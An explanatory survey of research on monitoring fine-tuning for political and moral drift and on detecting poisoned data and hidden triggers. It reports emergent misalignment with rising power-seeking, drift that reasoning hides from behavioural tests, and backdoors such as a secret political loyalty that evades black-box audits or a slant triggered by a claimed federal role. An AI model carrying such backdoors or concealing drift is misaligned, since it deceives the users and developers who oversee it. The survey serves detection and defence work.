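Fine-tuning is further training on a small, specialised dataset. A company might use it to improve a model's answers about the company's products. But training on one subject can also change a model's views on others, and a developer who tests only the intended skill won't notice. One possible safeguard is to track political or moral directions during training.

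### Political drift from 200 economics answers

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) showed that a small amount of data can shift a model's politics. They used 200 economics questions, each with a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer. Claude Opus 4 wrote the answers under instructions not to use partisan vocabulary or mention parties or politicians. The answers were dry and factually defensible, and they passed OpenAI's moderation checks.

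The researchers trained a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set, then asked the copies about subjects such as criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. GPT-4.1 also scored the political lean of each answer from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change in score from the original model on subjects outside the training data. Positive numbers are shifts to the left.

| Model | Training data | Examples | Shift |
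|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Economics, left-leaning | 200 | +0.168 |
| GPT-4.1 | Economics, right-leaning | 200 | −0.186 |
| GPT-4.1 | Practical business advice, left-leaning | 62 | +0.131 |
| GPT-4.1 | Practical business advice, right-leaning | 62 | −0.135 |
| GPT-4.1 | Workplace guidance that stresses structural causes | 50 | +0.152 |
| Gemma-3 12B | Economics, left-leaning | 200 | +0.09 |
| Gemma-3 12B | Economics, right-leaning | 200 | −0.04 |

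The business advice covered topics such as pricing and revenue forecasts, so a firm could cause this kind of drift by accident. The pattern of shifts was almost the same with three other judge models and with multiple-choice questions, which don't need a judge.

The model trained on balanced answers also moved to the right, so a balanced dataset doesn't guarantee zero drift. Graham and colleagues conclude that even balanced economics has right-leaning associations. But GPT-4.1 may have started left of centre, in which case learning to give balanced answers would look like a move to the right.

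To see how much of the shift required training, the researchers put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt instead. These examples reproduced most of the shift on new economics questions but much less on other subjects, especially for the right-leaning set. Part of the difference may come from the amount of data, since the prompt contained five examples, while training went through 200 examples four times.

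Some of the change was a general loss of caution rather than a move along the left–right axis, and a single left–right reading could miss it. On questions designed to draw out extreme views, the right-trained model's extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 for hard-right questions and from 0.11 to 0.31 for hard-left ones.

Outside researchers can't read GPT-4.1's activations, so they couldn't have tracked a direction during this training. They could have done so with Gemma-3, an open model, but its shifts were only about a quarter to a half as large, and an internal monitor would have to detect these smaller shifts. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data would make drift even harder to detect. In GPT-4.1, this mixing roughly halved the leftward drift and left a significant rightward shift on only two of ten political subjects.

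### Values that change early in training

Monitoring must also start early enough. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the stances that models expressed during two stages of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers, and preference optimisation then trains it to favour one of two answers. The researchers tested four Llama-3 and Qwen3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics at regular checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), and GPT-4o classified the answers as supporting, neutral or opposing.

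Models' stances changed quickly during supervised fine-tuning. When Llama-3-3B was trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points. That share came within the margin of error of its peak in the first 9% of training steps. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, its share of neutral answers hardly changed, but its share of supportive answers rose by 15 points. Both datasets were meant to teach general instruction-following, not views on immigration.

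Bhatia and colleagues report minimal drift from preference optimisation with standard data, but their figures don't fully support this. With one algorithm, SimPO, supportive answers rose by 18 points on immigration and 27 on climate change, both larger than the 15-point effect of Alpaca. The algorithm mattered even more when the researchers built pairs of answers that took opposite stances. Training Llama-3-3B to prefer the supportive answers raised its support for immigration by 53 points with DPO, but had no effect with PPO, which penalises departures from the earlier model.

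These are measurements of output, so they don't show when the activations changed. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found a similar pattern inside models, though not for values. The researchers refitted the direction for refusing requests at successive checkpoints and found that it moved most in the early stages, such as the first pass through the data. If a developer takes the first reading after that, most of the drift may already have happened.

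### How a monitor works

A basic monitor has five steps:

1. Before training, choose a direction d and scale it to length 1. Fix the layer, the token and a set of neutral prompts, which don't mention the trait.
2. At each checkpoint k, run the prompts through the model and average the activations to get h̄ₖ.
3. Project the average onto the direction: sₖ = h̄ₖ·d.
4. Subtract the value from before training: Δₖ = sₖ − s₀.
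5. Compare Δₖ with the drift in benign runs, which train the same model for the same time on harmless data.

The prompts should have the same system prompt at every checkpoint, because a persona can change the readings without any training.

Suppose higher readings along a political direction d indicate more conservative views. A developer fine-tunes one copy of a model on right-leaning economics and another on cooking advice.

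| Training steps | 0 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics: reading | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Cooking: reading | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Economics drift minus cooking drift | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The economics run drifted by 0.9 and the cooking advice run by 0.6, so an alarm set at 0.4 would go off for both. Fine-tuning on cooking advice can cause drift because it also changes the format of answers, and a political direction may respond to format, as Tam's tweet direction does. The economics run drifted only 0.3 more than the cooking advice run.

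Whether 0.3 is large depends on how much benign runs vary. Suppose three cooking runs with different random seeds drifted by 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the drifts follow a bell curve, another cooking run would have about a 6% chance of drifting by 0.9 or more, which is at least 0.3 above their average. With ten cooking runs that had the same average and spread, the estimated chance would fall to about 1%.

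The amount of drift a developer measures depends on the prompts used. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a word game called Taboo shifted activations three to five times as much on prompts about the game as on neutral ones. In the example above, prompts about taxes would therefore give a stronger signal, but they would mostly show that the model had learned the economics it was trained on. Prompts on contested issues outside the training data, such as policing, would more directly test for the spillover to other subjects that developers worry about. However, no fixed set of prompts will expose behaviour that appears only after a trigger the developer doesn't know about.

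### Persona vectors and seven traits

Monitors of this kind come from research on emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 to track such changes. The researchers prompt a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, and use the difference between the activations as a vector. These vectors predicted the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning caused. Adding the vectors while a model generated text caused misaligned behaviour, and subtracting them suppressed it.

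In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that expressed it and five that opposed it, and combined each prompt with 30 questions. The trait's direction was the mean difference in activations between the two sets of prompts, taken at the last token before the model replied. They then fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured drift along each direction.

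To flag dangerous checkpoints, they fitted a second model that uses the seven numbers to predict the share of misaligned answers. They calibrated it separately for each language model, using runs on four datasets, including bad medical advice and harmless school mathematics. They then tested it on 468 checkpoints from 36 runs on three other datasets. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if GPT-4o judged more than 6% of its answers misaligned.

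| What the monitor measures | Prediction method | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift on seven traits | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Drift on seven traits | Linear regression | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Drift on an "evil" persona vector | Linear regression | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Size of the activation change in any direction | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |

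The best alarm combined the linear readings nonlinearly. It was a random forest, which combines many yes-or-no rules, and it made far fewer errors than a weighted sum of the same seven readings. As the last row shows, measuring how far the average activation had moved, without any trait direction, also ranked checkpoints better than the weighted sum did. The choice of traits still mattered. A random forest using seven style directions, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints.

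The 2% false alarm rate depends on which safe checkpoints were in the test. Of the 251 safe checkpoints, 156 came from runs on number sequences, which caused little misalignment and little drift. The other 95 came from runs that became dangerous at some point, and they produced all five false alarms, a rate of about 5%.

The monitor rarely gave advance warning. In 16 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came at the same checkpoint as the misaligned answers. It came earlier in four runs and later in four. The monitor's advantage is that running 115 prompts without generating answers takes much less compute than repeatedly testing behaviour.

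### When harmless training looks like harmful training

Most of the drift in these experiments followed a single axis, towards less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking. Training on school mathematics moved Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B in nearly the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but by a different amount. In Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both the direction and the amount differed.

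The size of the drift is an unreliable sign of harmful training because it also depends on how long and how strongly a developer trains the model. Nghiem and colleagues therefore trained the models on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on safe answers to the same questions. The safe training moved Llama 72% as far as the dangerous training did, and Qwen 65% as far. The monitor still missed only 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9% of safe ones.

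A non-linear predictor can use the small differences in the seven-trait profile that remain even when drifts point in nearly identical directions. In Llama and Gemma, the drifts had a cosine of about 0.98 with the main axis, which leaves a component perpendicular to that axis about a fifth as long as the drift.

Such fine distinctions may not carry over to a new setting. The original monitors came from runs using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the monitors missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints, although the AUC remained above 0.9. A monitor calibrated on the smaller models transferred well to one 14-billion-parameter model, Phi-4, but missed every dangerous checkpoint in another, Qwen 2.5 14B. Recalibrating on Qwen's own runs cut the misses to 16.4%. Recalibration didn't help much when a model was misaligned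 before the monitored training began.

Calibrating a monitor also requires examples of the drift it is meant to catch. When calibration excluded all the harmful advice and extreme sports data, the monitors missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints. To build a political monitor the same way, researchers would first need a collection of partisan fine-tuned models and measurements of how their answers had changed.

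### Drift that reasoning hides

Internal readings are most useful when a model's answers are misleading about the effects of training. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found such a case in Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of the model on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful, and tested whether the copies would take opportunities to expand their own resources or access. Declining counted as the aligned answer. Kaplan took the internal readings with Nghiem and colleagues' published code.

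| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking reading, as a share of its full shift | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |
| Change in aligned answers, reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Change in aligned answers, reasoning off (points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

All changes are measured relative to a copy of the model trained only on correct advice. When 75% of the training data was harmful, tests with reasoning on would have shown no detectable change, even though most of the full shift in the power-seeking reading had already occurred. The drift was detectable when reasoning was turned off.

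Kaplan took the internal readings with reasoning off, before the model wrote anything, so they should match the answers it gives without reasoning better than those it gives after reasoning. The readings showed what the training had changed but didn't predict the model's answers after it reasoned. Misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in fewer than 2% of replies, so the model wasn't usually forming a misaligned plan and then concealing it. Even 256 tokens of reasoning removed most of the drift at the 75% dose. Kaplan suggests that reasoning may restore the effect of the original safety training, or that training on answers without reasoning mainly affects direct answers.

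The readings alone were poor evidence of harm. Training on correct medical advice shifted the power-seeking reading about twice as far as the harmful content shifted it further, but didn't make the model's choices less aligned. If both shifts were in the same direction, the correct-advice copy would have drifted two thirds as far from the original model as the fully harmful copy. The cooking example shows the same problem on a smaller scale.

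Two training runs on the same data with different random seeds differed by 16% of the full shift in power-seeking, so the 20% reading at the lowest dose in the table is barely distinguishable from noise. Using different test prompts changed the readings by only 1 to 3%, so error bars that cover only the choice of prompts would be much too small.

AI companies have their own reasons to want internal monitors. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards present-day safety work, partly because more of newer models' reasoning doesn't appear in their written output. Anthropic already bases some monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

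### Whether old directions keep their meaning

Subtracting a starting value makes sense only if the direction represents the same thing before and after training. Tsatsos (2026) tested this for harmful requests in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitting probes to four base models and applying them, unchanged, to chat and reasoning models trained from them. The mean-difference direction between safe and unsafe requests rotated by 17° to 35°, but the old probes worked about as well as before, with changes in AUC between −0.011 and 0.027 on the main test.

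This is encouraging for someone who wants to reuse a probe, but an unchanged AUC isn't enough for a drift monitor. If training adds 0.6 to every score, the monitor shows a drift of 0.6 even though the AUC stays the same.

One way to check for such a shift is to include some labelled left-wing and right-wing texts at every checkpoint. If their average readings are L and R, and the neutral prompts average N, then

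position = (N − (L + R)/2) / (R − L)

places the neutral prompts on a scale that moves with the texts. Suppose that in the earlier example L = 1 and R = 3 before training. The neutral prompts, at 2.0, have position 0. After the cooking run, all three readings are 0.6 higher, and the position is still 0. After the economics run, suppose L and R have also risen by 0.6, to 1.6 and 3.6, while the neutral prompts have reached 2.9. Their position is then 0.15. This correction could also hide real drift, however, if a more conservative model scores every text as more conservative.

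Some training makes old probes less accurate. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned post-trained models on invented documents describing an AI with unusual behaviour, such as promoting itself. They then tested truth probes fitted to the original models on statements about whether various people, companies and other things were real. The average AUC fell from 84% to 65% in Qwen3-14B, but only from 84% to 82% in the much larger Llama-3.3-70B.

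Despite the lower AUC, the probe may still have tracked what the model treated as true. The Qwen model had also begun to treat fictional companies as real. Its probability that the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, exists rose from 3% to 53%. An accurate probe would therefore have become worse at separating real things from fictional ones. Similarly, if a political probe's readings of partisan texts changed after training, the cause could be a change in what the direction represents or in how the model views those texts.

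Probe results also depend on which token is read. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for the authorship of texts before and after post-training. The old probes worked almost as well as before at tokens within the texts, but transferred only partially at the point where the model forms its answer. Nghiem and colleagues took their readings at that later point, the last token of the prompt. A political monitor should take readings at both places, since a change only at the later point could mean that the model has learned a new way of answering.

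Researchers can also check whether a direction found before fine-tuning still steers the model afterwards. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors from early versions of OLMo-3-7B, before post-training, still changed the behaviour of the final chat model. This suggests some directions survive very extensive training, but a vector can still steer the model even if the average reading along it no longer means the same thing.

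### The missing political experiment

Nghiem and colleagues and Kaplan tested their internal readings on misalignment traits. Nobody appears to have tested such a monitor on political or moral drift. Tam's comparison of Llama's base and Instruct versions involved a partisan direction, but it covered only the two finished models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) includes a model trained on documents about abortion in Kansas. Its method can show what a fine-tune was about, which is different from measuring which side of the debate the model has moved towards. Graham and colleagues propose using persona vectors to find out whether a single political identity causes the drift, but didn't run the experiment.

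A direct test would be to fine-tune an open model on several kinds of data, with at least five random seeds for each. Gemma-3 12B is a natural choice because Graham and colleagues have already measured its political drift and released their datasets.

| Training data | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Left-leaning and right-leaning economics answers | Produce political drift in opposite directions |
| Balanced answers to the same questions | Show the effect of the subject and style |
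| Cooking advice | Shows the effect of fine-tuning in general |
| Preferences for sports teams | Changes political answers without a clear lean |

The sports data comes from *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026). Terry fine-tuned one copy of a model to prefer coastal teams and another to prefer Southern teams, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both moved away from the original model's political beliefs, but usually in similar ways. A good left–right monitor should therefore not report that they moved to opposite sides.

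Before fine-tuning, the researchers would fit directions to partisan texts and to requests for statements by named politicians, using both the mean difference and the covariance-corrected probe. They would also fix directions for each moral foundation and, as controls, for length and formality, plus some random directions. At every checkpoint, they would measure the model's activations along all these directions on neutral prompts, on contested issues outside economics and on a fixed set of labelled texts. Checkpoints should be closest together at the start, when Bhatia and colleagues saw the largest changes.

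Comparing the opposite economics runs can separate political drift from general change. If the right-leaning run drifts by Δᴿ and the left-leaning run by Δᴸ, the political part is (Δᴿ − Δᴸ)/2 and the shared part is (Δᴿ + Δᴸ)/2. In the invented example, the right-leaning run drifted by 0.9. If a left-leaning run drifted by 0.3, both readings would have moved towards the conservative end, but the political part would be 0.3 and the shared part 0.6.

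The same arithmetic can be applied to answers. In Graham and colleagues' results, the political part was 0.177 for GPT-4.1 but only 0.065 for Gemma-3. Because Gemma-3's effect is so small, the first experiment should probably use more examples or longer training, then reduce the dose, as Kaplan did, to find where the monitor fails.

Researchers could compare the readings with the model's answers in behavioural tests at the same checkpoints. Those tests should include free-text and multiple-choice questions, and use judges who don't know which data the model was trained on. If the model can reason before answering, researchers should test it with reasoning on and off. They should calibrate the alarm on the economics runs, then test it on unfamiliar data, such as Graham and colleagues' workplace guidance. They should also count errors by run, because checkpoints from the same run are too similar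 to treat as independent.

An internal monitor would be worth having if it caught drift with less effort than a political questionnaire, or caught drift that the questionnaire missed. The researchers could test whether the political direction also helps cause the changed answers by subtracting the political part of the drift from the activations while the fine-tuned model writes. If its answers on policing and the environment moved back towards the original model's, and equally large subtractions along random directions did not have this effect, the direction would be part of how the economics training changed answers on other subjects.

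## Detecting poisoned data and hidden triggers

Training on economics answers shifted a model's politics on many subjects. Someone who poisons training data may instead want a political bias that appears only on one topic, or only after a trigger, such as a particular phrase or kind of user. Researchers call a behaviour with a hidden trigger a backdoor. A backdoor is much harder to detect than a broad shift, because a developer's test prompts may never trigger it.

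### Why averages miss a narrow bias

Suppose a monitor averages a political reading over 1,000 neutral prompts, and poisoned training shifts the reading by 3 units on ten of them (1%) but leaves the rest unchanged. The average then moves by 0.01 × 3 = 0.03. In the earlier example, the drifts of the harmless cooking runs had a standard deviation of 0.1, so ordinary variation between runs would hide this shift. Adding more neutral prompts wouldn't help, because it doesn't reduce the variation between runs.

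Looking at prompts one by one is better. If the change on an ordinary prompt has a standard deviation of 0.5, a change of 3 is six standard deviations and easy to spot. But the test set has to contain an affected prompt. If a trigger occurs in one in 10,000 prompts, a set of 115 prompts, the number used in Nghiem and colleagues' checkpoint monitor, would not include it 99% of the time.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) studied three Qwen-2.5 models with a hidden loyalty to one politician, which they show only in narrow circumstances. On ordinary chats, the models' next-token probabilities hardly differed from those of the original models. The KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, was below 0.006 nats, which means that the probability of any given set of next tokens changed by at most 5.5 percentage points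 on average. The activations might have changed more, but the researchers didn't measure them.

Auditors who questioned the models in five different ways found nothing unless they already knew which politician to ask about. Knowing only the circumstances didn't help. Even with the name, the most successful technique exposed the loyalty in at most 17% of responses. Inspecting the training data worked better. A monitoring model could identify poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though it raised more false alarms than when the share was higher. However, *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a backdoor once clean, contrasting data is added, so checking each dataset separately can miss the danger.

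Averages can still help, because some narrow training leaves a trace even on unrelated text. For 33 fine-tuned models, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* examined the average change in activations over the first few tokens of random web pages. An AI agent given this information identified the subject of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. But the trace mostly disappeared when the training data also included unrelated text, as a large dataset with a small poisoned part normally would.

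### Comparing a suspect model with a matched reference

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) look for hidden behaviour without assuming what it is. They fine-tune a reference model, a public model they believe is clean, until its activations match the suspect model's on about 10,000 ordinary chatbot prompts. These prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect model's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour.

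The researchers then run both models on a separate set of test prompts and measure how much the activations still differ at the last token of each prompt. One of their two scores adds up the cosine distances across layers:

s(x) = Σ (1 − cosine of the two models' activations at each layer).

The other uses the ordinary distance between the activations. Neither calculation involves a political direction or any labels.

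The test set has 518 groups of ten prompts, each on one theme. The researchers average the scores within a group and convert the result to a z-score,

z = (group average − benign average) / benign standard deviation.

A typical group has a z-score near 0. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 5% of harmless groups would score above 1.645.

The political test case is a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a left-leaning, pro-redistribution slant. The slant appears only when the user both claims a federal affiliation, such as working for the Department of Justice, and asks for a policy position.

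| Prompts | z, cosine distance | z, ordinary distance |
|---|---|---|
| Full trigger | 6.98 | 4.81 |
| Similar prompts that shouldn't trigger the slant | 3.69 | 3.00 |
| Discussing education policy | 3.14 | 2.82 |
| Claiming to be a civil rights lawyer | 3.01 | 2.80 |
| Questions that assume a political view | 2.77 | 2.64 |

The first two rows come from held-out examples made the same way as the backdoor's training data, which a real auditor wouldn't have. The last three are groups from the general test set. For education policy, a z-score of 3.14 means the cosine distance between the models was about 0.0057, twice the typical 0.0028. The paper describes the benign baseline in two ways, as a set of held-out prompts and as all 518 groups, so small differences between the upper and lower rows mean little.

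An auditor who knew nothing about the trigger would therefore find clues to both parts of it, policy questions and an official role. Neither part reliably produces the slant on its own, so the model's answers to these prompts might have looked normal.

The evidence is weak, though. This model had the lowest trigger score of the eight with backdoors, and the highest was 205. The top 5% of the ranking contains about 26 groups, but only 12 groups in the test set were relevant to this backdoor, so at least 14 of them are false leads. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 518 groups at 5%, an auditor would need a threshold of about 3.7, which none of the three groups reaches. The ranking suggests subjects to investigate, but a high score doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor.

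The method also works only if some test prompts are close in meaning to the trigger, which is impossible to arrange if the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters. An AI model wrote the test set without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few groups of prompts near the triggers by hand. They argue that any large collection of prompts would include similar ones. That is plausible for policy questions, but less certain for prompts in which the user mentions a government job.

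Trigger scores also depend on the reference model. Using a Llama model as the reference for two other Qwen backdoors lowered the scores from 10.4 to 3.0 and from 7.7 to 4.0.

Activation matching also requires matching prompts that don't trigger the bias. If they do, the reference model learns the bias too and the difference disappears. Activation matching would therefore miss a model that had become more conservative on everything, which is the change that an average detects best.

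The score also doesn't show which way a model leans. An auditor could find out by projecting the remaining difference between the two models' activations onto a political direction, which Haselhorst and colleagues didn't try. If the projection were near zero for sports questions but strongly liberal for policy questions from federal employees, the hidden behaviour would probably be political.

### Auditing answers alone

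Outside auditors usually can't see a commercial model's activations. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, use only its answers, and test whether they have changed between two dates:

1. Ask the same few questions on both dates, several times each.
2. Convert every answer into a vector with a text-embedding model.
3. Average the vectors for each date and compute the cosine between the two averages.
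4. For each question, shuffle the answers between the two dates at random and recompute the cosine. Repeat this many times.
5. Report a change if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a cosine as low as the real one.

The shuffles show how much two batches of answers can differ by chance. The auditor needs a list of sensitive topics but no definition of left or right.

To test the method, Kröger and Barkett gave commercial models neutral or biased system prompts. Some biased prompts told the model to hold particular religious beliefs. Others told it to believe a conspiracy theory and to let the theory influence its answers without mentioning it.

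| Bias | Models | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | 222 of 231 | 3 of 69 |
| Conspiracy theory | The same three | 185 of 186 | 2 of 114 |
| Conservative Christian | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

These are excellent results, but a bias planted through a system prompt is easier to detect than a backdoor. The prompt applies to every conversation, so every answer the auditors collected could reflect the bias. The method also averages across questions, so a bias that affected only one of five questions would move the average vector only a fifth as far as one that affected all five. If no question contained the trigger, the vector wouldn't move at all. Kröger and Barkett didn't test biases that came from training.

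The method also can't distinguish a political change from any other. Even correcting a typo in a system prompt can set off an alarm, so someone would then need to measure what had changed. A developer with access to the activations could use a political direction to do this.

### How well planted bias takes hold and survives removal

In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues planted positive or negative bias about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI in Llama-2-7b-chat, then tried to remove it. GPT-5-nano rated how negative the answers were on a scale from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.13.

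Planting negative bias worked much better than planting positive bias. Average negativity after planting negative bias ranged from 0.17 to 0.48, depending on the method. Planting positive bias never brought a score below 0.10, probably because the original model was already positive about these topics. Scores on the MMLU knowledge test usually stayed within 5 percentage points of the original 46%, so a developer who checked only general ability would probably not notice the bias.

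CROW is one of two tested defences that don't require knowing the trigger. It retrains the model so that its activations change more consistently from layer to layer. It weakened many of the biases, but one kind of negative bias largely survived, and the model's MMLU scores fell substantially. In some cases, removing a positive bias left the model more negative than it was originally.

CleanGen leaves the suspect model unchanged and compares its next-token probabilities with those of a trusted model. When the suspect model gives a token a much higher probability than the trusted model does, CleanGen uses the trusted model's token instead. This removed more of the bias with little loss of ability, but it requires having a trusted model and running both models at once.

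Negativity is only a rough measure of political bias. A negative answer about abortion could criticise abortion itself or the laws that restrict it. Das and colleagues also relied on GPT-5-nano's ratings without checking them against human judgments.

### When a known direction is enough

A known political direction is well suited to detecting a bias that affects most political subjects, because such a bias causes a general drift along that direction. It could also catch a bias on a single topic, such as Joe Biden, if the developer tests that topic separately. Testing 50 topics at the 5% level would produce two or three false alarms on average, so the developer should raise the threshold to a z-score of about 3.1.

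A trigger that combines two conditions calls for a grid of prompts. Suppose higher readings mean more conservative views, and a model has a reading of 2.0 on policy questions from ordinary users, on cooking questions from federal employees and on cooking questions from ordinary users. On policy questions from federal employees, its reading is 0.9. The effect of the combination is

0.9 − 2.0 − 2.0 + 2.0 = −1.1,

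a clear shift to the left that neither condition causes alone. A developer could cheaply test 50 policy topics with 40 kinds of user, but must look at each kind of user separately. If federal employees are one of the 40, averaging over all 2,000 combinations would shrink the shift to 0.03.

The developer should run the same grid on the original model. According to *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), a model's answers on political tests may depend on who it infers is asking. A slant that appears only for certain users therefore doesn't prove poisoning.

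There is some evidence that linear probes can detect hidden behaviour when the trigger is present. Haselhorst and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes fitted to generic pairs of contrasting prompts predicted when a model would switch to its hidden behaviour. None of the studies described here tested this with a political direction.

### When the topic or trigger is unknown

A developer who can't guess the topic or the trigger doesn't know what to measure with a political direction, and has to search for unexpected differences between models, for example by activation matching.

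Another method uses a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns features for two models at once. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used one to compare Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party that was unique to Qwen and one for American exceptionalism unique to Llama. Steering with each feature changed its model's answers as expected.

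The crosscoder learned these features without political labels, but earlier work had led the researchers to expect ideological differences, and they selected features that looked concerning. Most features that seemed unique to one model didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The method also had trouble in preliminary comparisons of a base model with its fine-tuned version, the comparison a developer worried about poisoning would usually want.

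A search can also amplify a hidden bias until it appears in ordinary answers. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) train a small add-on that makes the original model imitate the suspect model. The add-on is too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it mainly reproduces the most consistent one. An automated auditor's success rate rose from 37% to 70% for a hidden preference for owls, and from 33% to 100% for a preference for the soft drink Fanta. The researchers didn't test political preferences.

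Access to activations doesn't guarantee a better search. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an AI investigator 56 models with hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. With ten guesses per model, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs by chatting alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which has another model write many varied openings for the model being tested to continue. Sparse autoencoders, which analyse activations, helped little. A direction for attitudes to AI regulation might have exposed the hidden opposition quickly, but only if the investigator had thought to test that subject.
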